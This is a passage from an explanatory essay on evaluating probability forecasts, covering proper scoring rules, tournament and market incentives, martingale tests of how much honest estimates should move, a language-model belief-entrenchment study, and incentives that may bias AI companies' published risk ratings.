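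Good Judgment replied that it already knew about the flaw. It had raised the matter with IARPA, the US intelligence research agency behind the original tournament, but other participants voted against fixing it. The company also said its superforecasters' private platform uses a proper rule. Metaculus was already dividing by the full planned time in 2021. It calls this "score truncation", while Sempere and Lawsen call the same thing not truncating. Metaculus later credited Sempere with first suggesting the idea behind Peer scores.

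The RAND platform has closed, but a read-only archive remains. The platform began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, became INFER at the University of Maryland, and then moved to RAND. The RAND Forecasting Initiative says the archive covers 3,433 forecasters and 200,901 forecasts. The archive is useful for studying revisions because it shows how the crowd's estimate moved on each of 298 scored questions.

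The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) set out the platform's final rules. Only a forecaster's last estimate each day counted, and the leaderboards compared her Brier score with the crowd's. If she quit a question, her scoring on it stopped that day, but her scores for earlier days still counted.

A comment on Foretell shows a problem that better averaging can't fix. The question was whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. One of the site's top forecasters wrote that a "yes" would earn him a lot of points, while a "no" was years away and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". For him, a "yes" simply counted for more. If someone believes 10% but cares half as much about a score that arrives years later, her best report is

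0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%

even under a rule that would be proper for a more patient person. Long-range questions about AI disasters have the same structure.

### Prizes for the top few

Forecasters have a stronger incentive to exaggerate to win when a tournament has fewer questions. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament with 30 ordinary players and one who knew the true probability distribution behind every answer. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 10% expected from luck. Distorting two of her answers raised this to 17.3%. With about ten questions or more, distorting a single answer helped her much less.

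They also simulated a tournament with ten yes-or-no questions. The players most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. Honest forecasters with the same skill did worse than unskilled players, some of whom got lucky. Witkowski and colleagues report that people also submit forecasts they don't believe in real contests, such as an annual competition on the data-science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball results.

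Adding questions doesn't help if they all depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of predicting 2025 US politics from 2023, when the presidential election looked like an even bet. A forecaster who only wants to come first could answer every question as if one candidate had already won. Forecasts of AI capabilities could have the same weakness, since many depend on how fast the same few models improve.

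As one remedy, Sempere and Lawsen suggest a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. This gives forecasters less reason to chase first place, but also less reason to work hard if the tickets depend too little on accuracy.

Competition also discourages people from explaining their forecasts, because rivals can use the explanation. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they forecast. One said he commented less because "it's better for me not to share". The RAND platform asked for a written reason with each forecast and collected 183,752 of them, about nine for every ten forecasts. Asking evidently gets people to write reasons, though many of them may be thin.

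### Prediction markets

On large prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A trader's profit depends on the prices at which she buys and sells. If she buys at 30 cents and news raises the price to 60 cents, she can sell for a 30-cent profit or wait for the outcome. If she stops watching, she keeps her shares and may miss a good time to sell, but the market doesn't penalize her for a stale estimate.

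Markets have more trouble with distant events. *Forecasting rules and their flaws* notes that scoring people by profit discourages them from forecasting on long-term questions. Suppose a share costs 97 cents and pays $1 in ten years if a catastrophe hasn't happened by then. Even someone certain it won't happen would earn only about 0.3% a year by buying the share, less than a savings account usually pays. Unless the market pays interest on her stake, she has little reason to correct the price, so the implied 3% risk could stay too high for years.

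### Do people who update more forecast better?

The RAND platform told its users that the most accurate forecasters tend to update more often than average. The best-known evidence comes from the four-year geopolitical tournament that Schuler and colleagues used to test scoring rules. In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 400,000 of its forecasts on almost 500 questions. They measured how often people revised their estimates, how far they moved each time, and how often they repeated their previous estimate. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while less skilled ones tended to repeat their first estimate or make rare, large changes.

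The people who moved in small steps did better mainly because their first forecasts were better and left them less to correct, so their advantage doesn't show that making smaller changes would help other forecasters. Frequent updaters also looked at more information. The researchers didn't assign people to update more or less often, so frequent updating may be mostly a sign of skill or effort. A time-averaged score also favours frequent updaters automatically, because it penalises every day that an outdated forecast stands.

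On Metaculus, the crowd tended to have worse Brier scores on questions where its estimate had moved more during the second half of the question's life. The correlation was 0.26 across 1,374 resolved questions in a data set from March 2023, with movement measured as the sum of the squared changes. The crowd may still have been updating rationally, because some questions are harder than others, and surprising news both moves the estimate and makes earlier estimates look bad. The correlation for AI questions was similar, at 0.28, but it came from only 33 questions and could easily be chance.

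A grader therefore shouldn't reward a forecaster just for revising often, or penalise one whose estimates changed a lot, because either could be the right response to the news.

### What carries over to a company with no rivals

An AI company that rates the risk from its own models is usually the only one forecasting that exact event, so a grader can't give it a Peer score. A Baseline score, which compares the forecast with 50%, would be almost meaningless because almost any low estimate would score very well until a catastrophe happens. A company that put the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year would earn +98.6 for every year without one, and a company that put it at 0.1% would earn +99.9.

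Outside evaluators could supply the missing comparison by estimating the probability of the same event on the same day. They should record their estimates before they see the company's, for the same reason that Metaculus hides the Community Prediction. The grader should also choose the evaluators in advance, because adding a careless evaluator could make the company look better, just as Bailey's score improved when Cedar joined.

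Expiry dates may be the easiest practice to adopt. Anthropic's ratings could lapse after six months, the longest gap it expects between risk reports, unless the company reaffirmed them. But a lapsed rating shouldn't score zero the way a lapsed forecast does on Metaculus, because a company could then avoid a bad score by not updating its rating when its risks seemed to be rising. The grader could keep scoring the old rating and label it out of date.

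The hardest problem is the small number of questions. When Metaculus tried ranking people by their average Peer score, the leaders had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. Metaculus now adds scores of zero for anyone with fewer than 40 questions, to bring their total to 40. Anthropic's February report rated only four risks, and revising those ratings doesn't add questions.

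## How much should an honest estimate move over time?

A forecaster's revisions can show whether she responds sensibly to news, even before the outcome is known. The reasoning starts from the martingale property, the rule that a rational forecaster's expected future probability for an event equals her current one.

The proof is short. Suppose she is about to read a report that will turn out either alarming or reassuring. Let *a* be the chance that it is alarming, *p*₁ the probability she would give the event after an alarming report, and *p*₂ the probability she would give it after a reassuring one. She will read one or the other, so her probability today must be

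*p* = *a* × *p*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *p*₂

The right-hand side is also the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. More kinds of report would only add terms to the average.

A forecaster who expects her estimate to be higher next month on average should raise it now. But she may still know which way it will probably move. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. Her estimate has a 99% chance of rising by one point and a 1% chance of falling by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

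The rule also allows long drifts. In the earlier example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, an honest forecaster starts the ten-year question at 18%. If nothing happens, she says 17% after one year and 2% after nine. Each year, the 2% chance that her estimate would jump to 100% balanced the likely fall, so the steady decline doesn't show that she should have started lower.

The risk estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4 followed this pattern. In January 2025, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032 at just over 1%. The estimate rose to 3.1% on 18 February, halved the next day, and was down to 0.004% by 24 February, according to Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* Earlier that month, Paul Chodas, who directs the NASA centre that tracks such objects, had said the probability would probably go up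 and then at some point fall rapidly to zero (Michigan Public, 2025).

That is consistent with the rule, even though it sounds like a foreseeable revision. Suppose there are 100 equally likely tracks, one of which hits the Earth, and a new observation rules out 25 of them. The dangerous track has a 75% chance of surviving, which would raise the probability of impact to 1 in 75, and a 25% chance of being ruled out, which would lower it to zero. The average is still 1%. Chodas could properly expect the next move to be a small rise, but not a tripling. If the probability had more than a one-third chance of reaching 3%, those cases alone would bring the average above 1%. In general, as Carlsmith notes, an honest estimate has at most a 1/*x* chance of ever growing *x*-fold.

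### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin used the martingale property to test how much an estimate moves. They measure movement as the sum of the squared revisions, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current estimate. Uncertainty is therefore largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

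To see why, take one revision from *p* to *q* and subtract the fall in uncertainty from the movement:

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The forecaster already knows *p* and expects *q* to equal *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same holds for every later revision, and therefore for their sum. No uncertainty is left at resolution, so the total movement she should expect from now until then, including the final jump to 0% or 100%, is *p*(1 − *p*).

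For an estimate of 20%, the expected sum of squared revisions is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, however the news arrives. If she learns nothing until resolution, she has a 20% chance of a squared revision of 0.64 and an 80% chance of one of 0.04, which average 0.16. If she first moves to either 0% or 40%, with equal chances, that step adds 0.04. Later revisions add an average of 0.24 if she moved to 40% and nothing if she moved to 0%, so the expected total is again 0.16. The revisions have to be squared because, as Augenblick and Rabin point out, the plain distances have no such limit, since enough tiny steps can add up to any distance.

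Here are two forecasters who both start at 20% and end at 0%.

| Path | Squared revisions | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 60, 20, 60, 0% | 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 20, 15, 10, 5, 0% | 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 | 0.01 |

The first path moved about five times as much as expected and the second a sixteenth as much, but neither is enough to show that a forecaster was dishonest. If the event could happen in any of four periods, and each period without it lowered an honest forecaster's estimate by five points, she would follow the second path 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, her estimate would jump to 100% along the way, for a total movement between 0.64 and 0.91. The average movement over all these cases is 0.16.

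A rational forecaster's estimate can also move a lot. Suppose her estimate starts at 20%, and would rise to 75% if a strong lead appeared and drop to 0% if none did. If the lead appears and then falls through, taking her estimate to 0%, her total movement is 0.87, which is more than the zigzag's. This happens about 7% of the time. Under a general bound that Augenblick and Rabin prove, a single path starting at 20% would need movement above about 2.2 for a grader to reject rationality with 95% confidence.

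The exact zigzag is rarer, and a rational forecaster would have at most a 1 in 45 chance of producing it. But almost any path is improbable when described in such detail, and a grader who looks for odd patterns afterwards will usually find one. The evidence would be stronger if the grader had named the pattern in advance or had seen it on many questions.

The test works over any period, so a grader can use it long before anything resolves. After publishing 20, 60, 20 and 60%, the first forecaster had moved by 0.48, while her uncertainty had risen from 0.16 to 0.24. If she did this on many questions, a grader could conclude, without knowing any outcomes, that she was overreacting.

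### What the movement test has found

Augenblick and Rabin show how common mistakes affect the two quantities. In one of their examples, a forecaster at 20% gets a clue that is right 80% of the time. A rational forecaster moves to 50% if the clue favours the event and to 6% if it doesn't. Someone who gives the clue double weight moves to 80% or 1.5%, and someone who gives it half weight moves to 33% or 11%. The clue favours the event 32% of the time, which gives these averages:

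| Forecaster | Average next estimate | Average movement | Average fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 20% | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Overreacts | 27% | 0.138 | 0.098 |
| Underreacts | 18% | 0.011 | 0.022 |

They then applied the test to real forecasts. The largest set of personal estimates came from the geopolitical tournament that Schuler and colleagues also used, and covered 3,408 forecasters and 291 events from 2011 to 2014. Movement was 1.20 times the fall in uncertainty, so the estimates moved about 20% more than they should have. Random reporting errors also inflate the ratio, but to explain a figure this high, errors in estimates near 50% would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Excess movement was also a stable trait. Among people who made an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess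 movement in the second half.

The baseball site Fangraphs, which estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, had a ratio of 0.93, so its estimates moved slightly too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair had a ratio of 1.05, or 1.01 once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. But a ratio near 1 doesn't rule out errors, because Betfair's prices overreacted early in games and underreacted later, and the two errors nearly cancelled. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the same test to separate such errors by the strength of the evidence. Its main finding is that estimates move too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence.

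The movement test can also detect a fault that calibration misses. Someone who bases each day's forecast only on the latest clue can be perfectly calibrated. But her forecasts will swing back and forth without becoming any more certain, so their movement will far exceed the fall in her uncertainty.

### Do revisions predict the next revision?

Economists had been testing revisions in another way since the 1980s. If a forecaster uses all her information, her last revision shouldn't help anyone predict her next one. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, checked this by measuring the correlation between successive revisions of forecasts for the economy, energy use and oil prices. The correlation should have been zero on average, but it was positive in 50 of 51 tests, so upward revisions tended to follow upward revisions.

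Smoothing would produce this pattern. Suppose a forecaster always moves her published estimate a share *s* of the way to her real belief. Her next revision is then

next revision = *s* × (change in her belief) + (1 − *s*) × (last revision)

Changes in a forecaster's belief are unpredictable, but her published revisions become partly predictable if each one holds back a share *s* of the gap between her last published estimate and her current belief. If her belief jumps from 20% to 60% and stays there, and *s* is one half, she publishes 40%, 50% and 55%, and each revision is half the size of the last. A grader can estimate *s* by plotting each revision against the previous one and measuring the slope.

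You can't tell from the slope in Nordhaus's test whether a forecaster holds back to protect her reputation or because she sincerely underrates new evidence. A crowd's average can fail the test even if every member is honest. If half the members read the news on Monday and half on Tuesday, the average moves the same way on both days. The test therefore suits one forecaster's estimates better than a median like the Metaculus Community Prediction.

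It also needs a lot of data. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, by Nordhaus and Durlauf, used about 1,200 revisions by four major forecasters and their consensus. The Bank of England's *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts* had about 23 monthly forecasts for each of seven future inflation rates. When each series is short, a grader can pool revisions across events, as *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) proposes. Companies revise AI risk ratings only a few times a year, so a grader would have to pool those revisions.

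### Should people expect to become more worried about AI?

Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* applies the martingale property to fears of an AI catastrophe. He noticed that people who thought a catastrophe unlikely became much more worried whenever an impressive new model came out. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but many had expected AI to keep improving, and he thinks those people should have been more worried beforehand.

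In his main example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But from a distance she may fail to imagine how frightening such a model would be, and assume it would raise her estimate only to 20%. She then says 18% today, when she could have foreseen that her estimate would rise by 24 points on average.

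Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. This implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI arrived, and on reflection he expected to be more frightened than that once it did. He soon more than doubled his estimate. By his own rule, he should have given such an increase at most a 50% chance, so the doubling alone is weak evidence of a mistake. His account of how he reached the 5% is more persuasive evidence.

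The rule is much stricter for tiny probabilities. Carlsmith cites a sceptic, David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should see at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will ever rise to 0.2%. The same applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% should see at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

Some people should still expect to become more worried. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that has an 80% chance of leading to a waterfall. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Likewise, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely, but probably survivable,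 should expect her estimate of the risk to rise as AI advances. But if it jumps from 8% to 50%, she must have learned something about how dangerous advanced AI would be, or her first estimate was wrong.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected to *Predictable updating about AI risk* on the grounds that predictable updating isn't always irrational. The commenter cited work by the economists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson on financial markets, where interest-rate forecasts seem to keep moving in the same direction. This can happen when people are learning about a trend that changes slowly, since they may err the same way for years and the pattern may be obvious only afterwards. The objection doesn't refute the martingale property, which concerns what forecasters could have expected at the time. But it does mean that an outsider can't infer irrationality from a single run of rising estimates.

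Carlsmith had said that large swings are fine as long as the expected change is zero. Another reader defended the rule against constant changes of mood, replying that a rational forecaster has at most a 2/3 chance of going from 20% to 30%, and then at most a 7/8 chance of going back. The chance of ten round trips is therefore less than 0.5%. Someone who expects to alternate between two levels of worry all year isn't treating either as a proper estimate.

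The rule assumes that people trust their future judgement, which is its main weakness when applied to them. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying who knows she will think a crash likely once she is on the plane, but shouldn't raise her estimate today because of that. A sceptic could accept the mathematics and still say that his own future alarm about AI would be a similar bias. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self more, because he will have seen more evidence by then, but he calls this a judgement call.

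The rule also assumes that people have already worked out what they would conclude from each possible piece of news, which they rarely have. Someone may simply notice a better argument. In that case, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving straight to the better number, which rules out making the change gradually to look consistent with an old mistake.

### A martingale test for language models

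He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable revisions in the written reasoning of language models. They compared a model's belief early in its reasoning with its later belief, and fitted a straight line:

change in belief = *m* × (earlier belief) + constant

The slope *m* is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that the higher a model's first estimate is, the further up the model tends to revise it, a pattern called belief entrenchment.

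The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. It ran each model with no special instructions, with instructions to think critically, and with instructions to favour its first opinion. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. The slope averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. A slope of 0.037 means a model that starts 50 points higher moves up about two points more with each step of reasoning.

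On forecasting questions, steeper slopes were associated with worse Brier scores. Models with a slope near zero did slightly better than always guessing 50%, and those with a slope of about 0.04 did slightly worse. He et al. found no such link for the decisions on papers, possibly because acceptance is a noisy measure of quality. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the slopes differed clearly from zero.

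Another model, usually GPT-4o, inferred the beliefs from the text. Independent random errors in its reading of the earlier belief would lower the slope, so they can't explain the positive results. But a tested model may state an opinion cautiously at first and more firmly later without changing its underlying belief, which would look like entrenchment. The experiments also gave the models no new outside evidence, and all six models are now well behind the best ones. The method is still promising for AI forecasters, because a grader can have them answer hundreds of questions in a day and test their revisions without waiting for outcomes.

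### Dates, starting points and small samples

The martingale property applies to the probability of a fixed event and to the mean of a quantity, but not to the median, which forecasters often use for AI dates. Suppose someone gives a 51% chance that a capability arrives in 2030 and a 49% chance that it arrives in 2060. Her median is 2030. If she learns tomorrow which date is right, her median will either stay the same or jump 30 years, so on average it will move almost 15 years later. She has done nothing wrong, and her mean, which is late 2044, has no expected change.

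Augenblick and Rabin prove that the expected movement of a mean equals the expected fall in the variance of the forecast, so a grader can't tell whether a forecaster's mean date moved too much without knowing the range of dates she considered possible. If she thinks the capability might never arrive, she has no mean date at all. The simplest solution is to ask for the probability that it will arrive by a fixed date.

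Passing these tests also doesn't show that the starting estimate was good. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters started at 60% when they should have started at 50%, then updated correctly. Even with 100 questions, the movement test flagged them only 6% of the time, about the same as its false-alarm rate. A simpler test of whether revisions averaged zero flagged them 52% of the time, but only after the evidence had made them nearly certain of the answers. Before resolution, a company that never changes its estimate passes because its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero.

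The movement test is also weak for small probabilities. If a company raised its estimate of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, the movement would be only 0.00008, far below the 0.001 it should have expected by resolution. The 1/*x* limit is more informative here, since the company should have put the chance of a tenfold rise at 10% or less.

Finally, the tests need many separate questions. In the simulations, when forecasters moderately overreacted, the movement test caught them 10% of the time with 10 questions, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement is at least 3. A grader could expect to reach that total after about 19 questions had resolved if the estimates started at 20%, but would need about 300 for catastrophes that started at 1%.

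## When does it pay to hedge early or to change one's mind slowly?

A forecaster whose revisions are predictable may be misreading the evidence, or she may have a reason to publish something other than what she believes. She can shade her estimate towards 50% or towards the consensus. She can exaggerate, moving away from the consensus to stand out. She can smooth her revisions, moving her published estimate in small steps towards a belief she already holds. Or she can avoid numbers and write that she "cannot rule out" a disaster, which fits any probability above zero. Shading and vague wording are forms of hedging, because they limit the harm to her if she is seen to be wrong.

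A proper scoring rule rewards none of these four habits, so any motive for them must come from outside the score. Under the Brier score, publishing *q* while believing *p* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected penalty, whether the forecaster is being timid, bold or slow. Vague wording can't be scored until someone turns it into a number.

Even a weak motive can shift a forecast, though, because small departures from the forecaster's belief barely worsen her expected score. If she believes 30% and publishes 35%, her expected penalty rises by only 0.0025. Suppose her employer likes high numbers, and she gains *k* × *q* from publishing *q* when she believes *p*. She then minimises (*q* − *p*)² − *kq*, so her best report is *p* + *k*/2, which is above *p* for any positive *k*. If *k* is 0.1, she adds five percentage points.

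### Paying for a change of mind

People may smooth because readers treat a large revision as an admission of error. Suppose a forecaster pays the Brier score plus an equal penalty on the square of each revision, and thinks only about the report in front of her. If her last published estimate was *r*, she minimises

(*q* − *p*)² + (*q* − *r*)²

and the best *q* is halfway between *p* and *r*. When her belief jumps from 20% to 60% and stays there, she publishes 40%, then 50%, then 55%.

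Moving gradually lowers her total penalty. Going straight to 60% would add 0.16 in revision penalties, while the gradual path adds about 0.053 for revisions and 0.053 for inaccuracy over all her reports, or 0.107 in total. If she planned ahead, she would move a little faster, because closing the gap now also makes her later reports more accurate. Her best path would be about 45%, 54% and 58%, with a total penalty of 0.099. If revisions were penalized three times as heavily as inaccuracy, the short-sighted forecaster would move more slowly, closing only a quarter of the remaining gap each time, to 30%, 37.5% and 43%.

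Nordhaus's slope test can detect this habit, given enough revisions, and a reader who already knows about it can undo it. When the estimate goes from 20% to 40%, she doubles the step and infers a belief of 60%. The habit harms those who take the figures at face value. A regulator who has decided to act at 55% would act on the first honest report, but must wait two more reports for the smoothed estimate to reach 55%. If reports come every three to six months, as Anthropic expects its own to, the delay is six months to a year.

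### Trying to look well informed

Readers have some reason to distrust large revisions. The most accurate forecasters in the big geopolitical forecasting tournament revised their forecasts in small steps, mainly because their first estimates were good. Once people know this, they can easily make themselves look like good forecasters by revising in small steps too.

Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, modeled this kind of temptation. When someone forecasts the same thing repeatedly, the pattern of her forecasts reveals something about her ability before anyone knows the outcome. A rational forecaster therefore compromises between being accurate and copying the pattern typical of able forecasters. If able forecasters revise little, a weaker one will revise her early estimate too little.

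Ehrbeck and Waldmann then tested the idea on professional forecasters, and the data contradicted it. According to a survey by Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, the forecasters who made larger changes had larger errors. Changes were also positively correlated with errors, which suggests that forecasters tended to move too far. They were therefore biased towards the habits of the least accurate forecasters, which nobody would copy on purpose. Ehrbeck and Waldmann saw this as consistent with a psychological explanation. Some forecasters may still have smoothed their changes to protect their reputations, but if so, a stronger tendency in the opposite direction outweighed it.

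Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, also predict stubbornness late in the series, but they predict that the first estimate will be too bold. They model a manager who makes a series of investment decisions and wants to look like a fast learner. Early on, he exaggerates his own information. Later he responds too little to new information, because a big change of course would suggest that he had misjudged things at the start. A forecaster with the same motive might believe 35% and open at 50%, then stay near 50% after her belief had fallen to 20%.

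Marinovic and colleagues point out that observers in this model judge the manager only by his actions and never see the outcome. The model therefore fits forecasts of AI catastrophe fairly well, since most of them have no outcome to check. It fits less well in another respect, because the manager knows how good his information is, and a company assessing a new kind of risk may not.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) explains why a forecaster who wants a reputation for accuracy might not publish her most accurate estimate. Suppose public information leads everyone to expect the economy to grow by 2%, and a forecaster has equally reliable private evidence pointing to 6%. Her honest forecast is 4%, halfway between the two. Clients who assume she is honest can work backwards from 4% to learn that her evidence pointed to 6%. She expects growth of 4%, so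 she expects that evidence to look two points off. She would rather clients thought it had pointed to 4%, so she publishes 3%, halfway between 2% and 4%. The theory covers only a single report, so it makes no prediction about how early and late forecasts differ.

In general, if an honest forecast would give a forecaster's private evidence weight *w*, she gives it *w*² instead. The incentive to underweight it disappears if her evidence is perfect or there is no public information.

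Ottaviani and Sørensen also consider a contest in which the most accurate forecaster wins a prize and shares it with anyone equally close. Honest forecasts cluster around the public expectation, so a forecaster who moves away from it loses little chance of being right and has fewer people to share with. With the same evidence, the motives lead to these forecasts:

| What the forecaster wants | Weight on her own evidence | Published forecast |
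|---|---|---|
| A small error | 0.50 | 4.0% |
| A reputation for good evidence, with trusting clients | 0.25 | 3.0% |
| To win a large contest | 0.62 | 4.5% |

Clients who understand the reputational motive won't take a forecast of 3% at face value, and Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the forecaster then cannot fully convey her evidence. In one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to abandon), she reports only "high" or "low". If growth has a standard deviation of two points around the expected 2%, clients read "high" as 3.1%, whether her evidence pointed to 3% or 6%. Her forecasts are unbiased but crude. Company risk ratings such as "low" and "very low" somewhat resemble these forecasts, although a company may just have no good way to calculate a number.

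The shading result depends on the forecaster not knowing her own ability better than her clients do. If she does know it better, she has a reason to exaggerate, because people with better evidence tend to depart further from the consensus. The result also depends on clients being free to judge her however they like afterwards. If they commit in advance to judging her by the size of her error, she again does best by reporting what she believes. A grader therefore has a good reason to publish the scoring rule before the forecasts come in.

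### Which motive wins in practice?

Marinovic and colleagues fitted a model combining the reputational and contest motives to *Business Week*'s annual forecasts of US economic growth from 1972 to 2004. Forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, compared with about 0.13 if they had reported their beliefs honestly. The wish to stand out seemed to dominate, and the estimated role of reputation was close to zero. But forecasters who were overconfident in their own information would produce the same figures even without either motive, and the method assumes that everyone starts from the same prior belief.

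Forecasters can't win publicity with anonymous forecasts, yet forecasts in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters were even more spread out than *Business Week*'s. This counts somewhat against publicity as the explanation, though forecasters often seem to submit to the survey the numbers they have already prepared for public release. In *Forecaster Misbehavior*, Broer and Kohlhas found that individuals in the anonymous survey overreact to both public and private information, whereas a wish to stand out would explain only the extra weight on private information.

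There is also some evidence of early caution. Marinovic and colleagues cite studies in which financial analysts stayed closer to the consensus when they had less experience and when the outcome was further away. This, too, could be honest, because an analyst who knows little beyond what everyone knows should stay near the consensus.

These economists and analysts have many rivals and soon learn the outcome, so the findings are probably a better guide to AI forecasting contests than to AI companies. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) reports that the common belief that exaggeration stops helping once a contest has enough questions was folklore, with no theoretical analysis behind it. Exaggeration is a severe problem when there is only one question. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* notes that the best performers on any one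 question are invariably overconfident. If an AI disaster happens, the person who looks most prescient will probably have published an extreme number. Witkowski and colleagues prove that a rule for picking a single winner can make honesty strictly the best policy only if the rule involves some randomness.

### One well-timed prediction, or the whole path?

An evaluator who suspects a forecaster of shaping his forecasts to impress her could ignore most of the sequence. *Evaluating Strategic Forecasters* (Deb, Pai and Said, 2018) models a politician who may hire an election forecaster for her next campaign and watches his predictions during the current one. He gets a noisy clue in each period, and a good forecaster's clues are right more often than a weak one's. He cares only about getting the job. If the politician could see the clues, she would look for consistency as well as accuracy, because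 reliable clues mostly agree. But she sees only what he reports, so he can fake consistency by repeating his first answer.

Deb and colleagues prove that an employer who doesn't hire partly at random does best to choose one date, ask the forecaster on that date which outcome is more likely, and hire him if he turns out to be right. The choice of date matters. Suppose a good forecaster's clues are right 80% of the time, a weak forecaster's are right 60% of the time, and each predicts the outcome that most of his clues favour.

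| Clues received | Good forecaster is right | Weak forecaster is right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 5 | 94% | 68% | 26 |
| 9 | 98% | 73% | 25 |
| 21 | 99.9% | 83% | 17 |

The politician should ask after the fifth clue. Deb and colleagues compare this to a teacher deciding how long to allow for one hard true-or-false question. Everyone guesses if they have too little time and gets it right if they have too much.

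This is compatible with the case for time-weighted scores, because the two answer different needs. The forecaster in this model wants to pass a test, and the politician can't pay him according to his score. When Deb and colleagues let her make payments that depend on the outcome, she can hire good forecasters without also hiring bad ones. A forecaster who cares about expected score has no reason to fake consistency, so a proper average can use all the estimates. It also measures how well the forecasts served people who relied on them before the outcome was known, which the politician doesn't care about. Scoring on a single date makes more sense when the only thing at stake is one pass-or-fail decision, such as whether a government keeps an evaluator on contract.

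It wouldn't work well for catastrophes. If a good forecaster puts the chance at 1% and a weak one at 5%, both will predict "no" and probably pass. Deb and colleagues accept that when one outcome is much likelier beforehand, the best policy may be to hire everyone or no one. Their result can also fail when there are more than two outcomes. In one of their three-outcome examples, the evaluator does better by asking the forecaster to rule out one outcome early and choose between the other two later. A question about whether a capability will arrive before 2030, in the 2030s, or after that would also have three outcomes.

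### What pulls on a company's risk rating?

An AI company has a stake in its own rating, which makes it more like a stockbroker's analyst than a contestant. In Marinovic and colleagues' model of partisan forecasters, a reward for leaning one way biases the forecast. The bias grows with the reward and with the quality of the forecaster's private information, and it shrinks as public information improves. This is worrying for AI because companies hold much of the evidence about their own models. The survey also cites evidence that bias among stock analysts tends to fall when more of them compete, which supports having outside evaluators publish estimates too.

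A company may understate a risk because a higher rating could oblige it to add costly safeguards or delay a release. Suppose the obligation starts at 10%, and the company would accept an expected Brier score up to 0.01 worse to avoid it. If it believes the risk is between 10% and 20%, it does best by publishing a figure just under 10%. If it believes the risk is above 20%, the loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit. The incentive to understate is therefore strongest near the threshold. The company also benefits from delaying an increase, since each report below 10% postpones the expense.

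Blame pushes the other way. A company that rated a risk "very low" before a disaster will suffer far more than one that raised a false alarm. If a miss counts ten times as heavily as a false alarm, a company that believes 2% does best by publishing

(0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98) = 17%

An estimate a little under 10% could therefore come from a company that believes it, from one that believes 15% and wants to avoid the safeguards, or from one that believes 1% and fears blame.

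Companies and commentators also have a reason to warn early and vaguely. Someone who writes in 2026 that she "cannot rule out" an AI-assisted attack can claim foresight if it happens and say she never called it likely if it doesn't. If she had published her actual belief of 2%, her Brier score after an attack would be 0.96, hardly better than the 1.00 of someone who had called it impossible. She therefore has a reason to leave the number out, though this needn't change what she believes or how high a number she would give. She also has a reason to warn early, because an earlier warning will look more impressive if the attack happens.

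### Separating the estimate from the precaution

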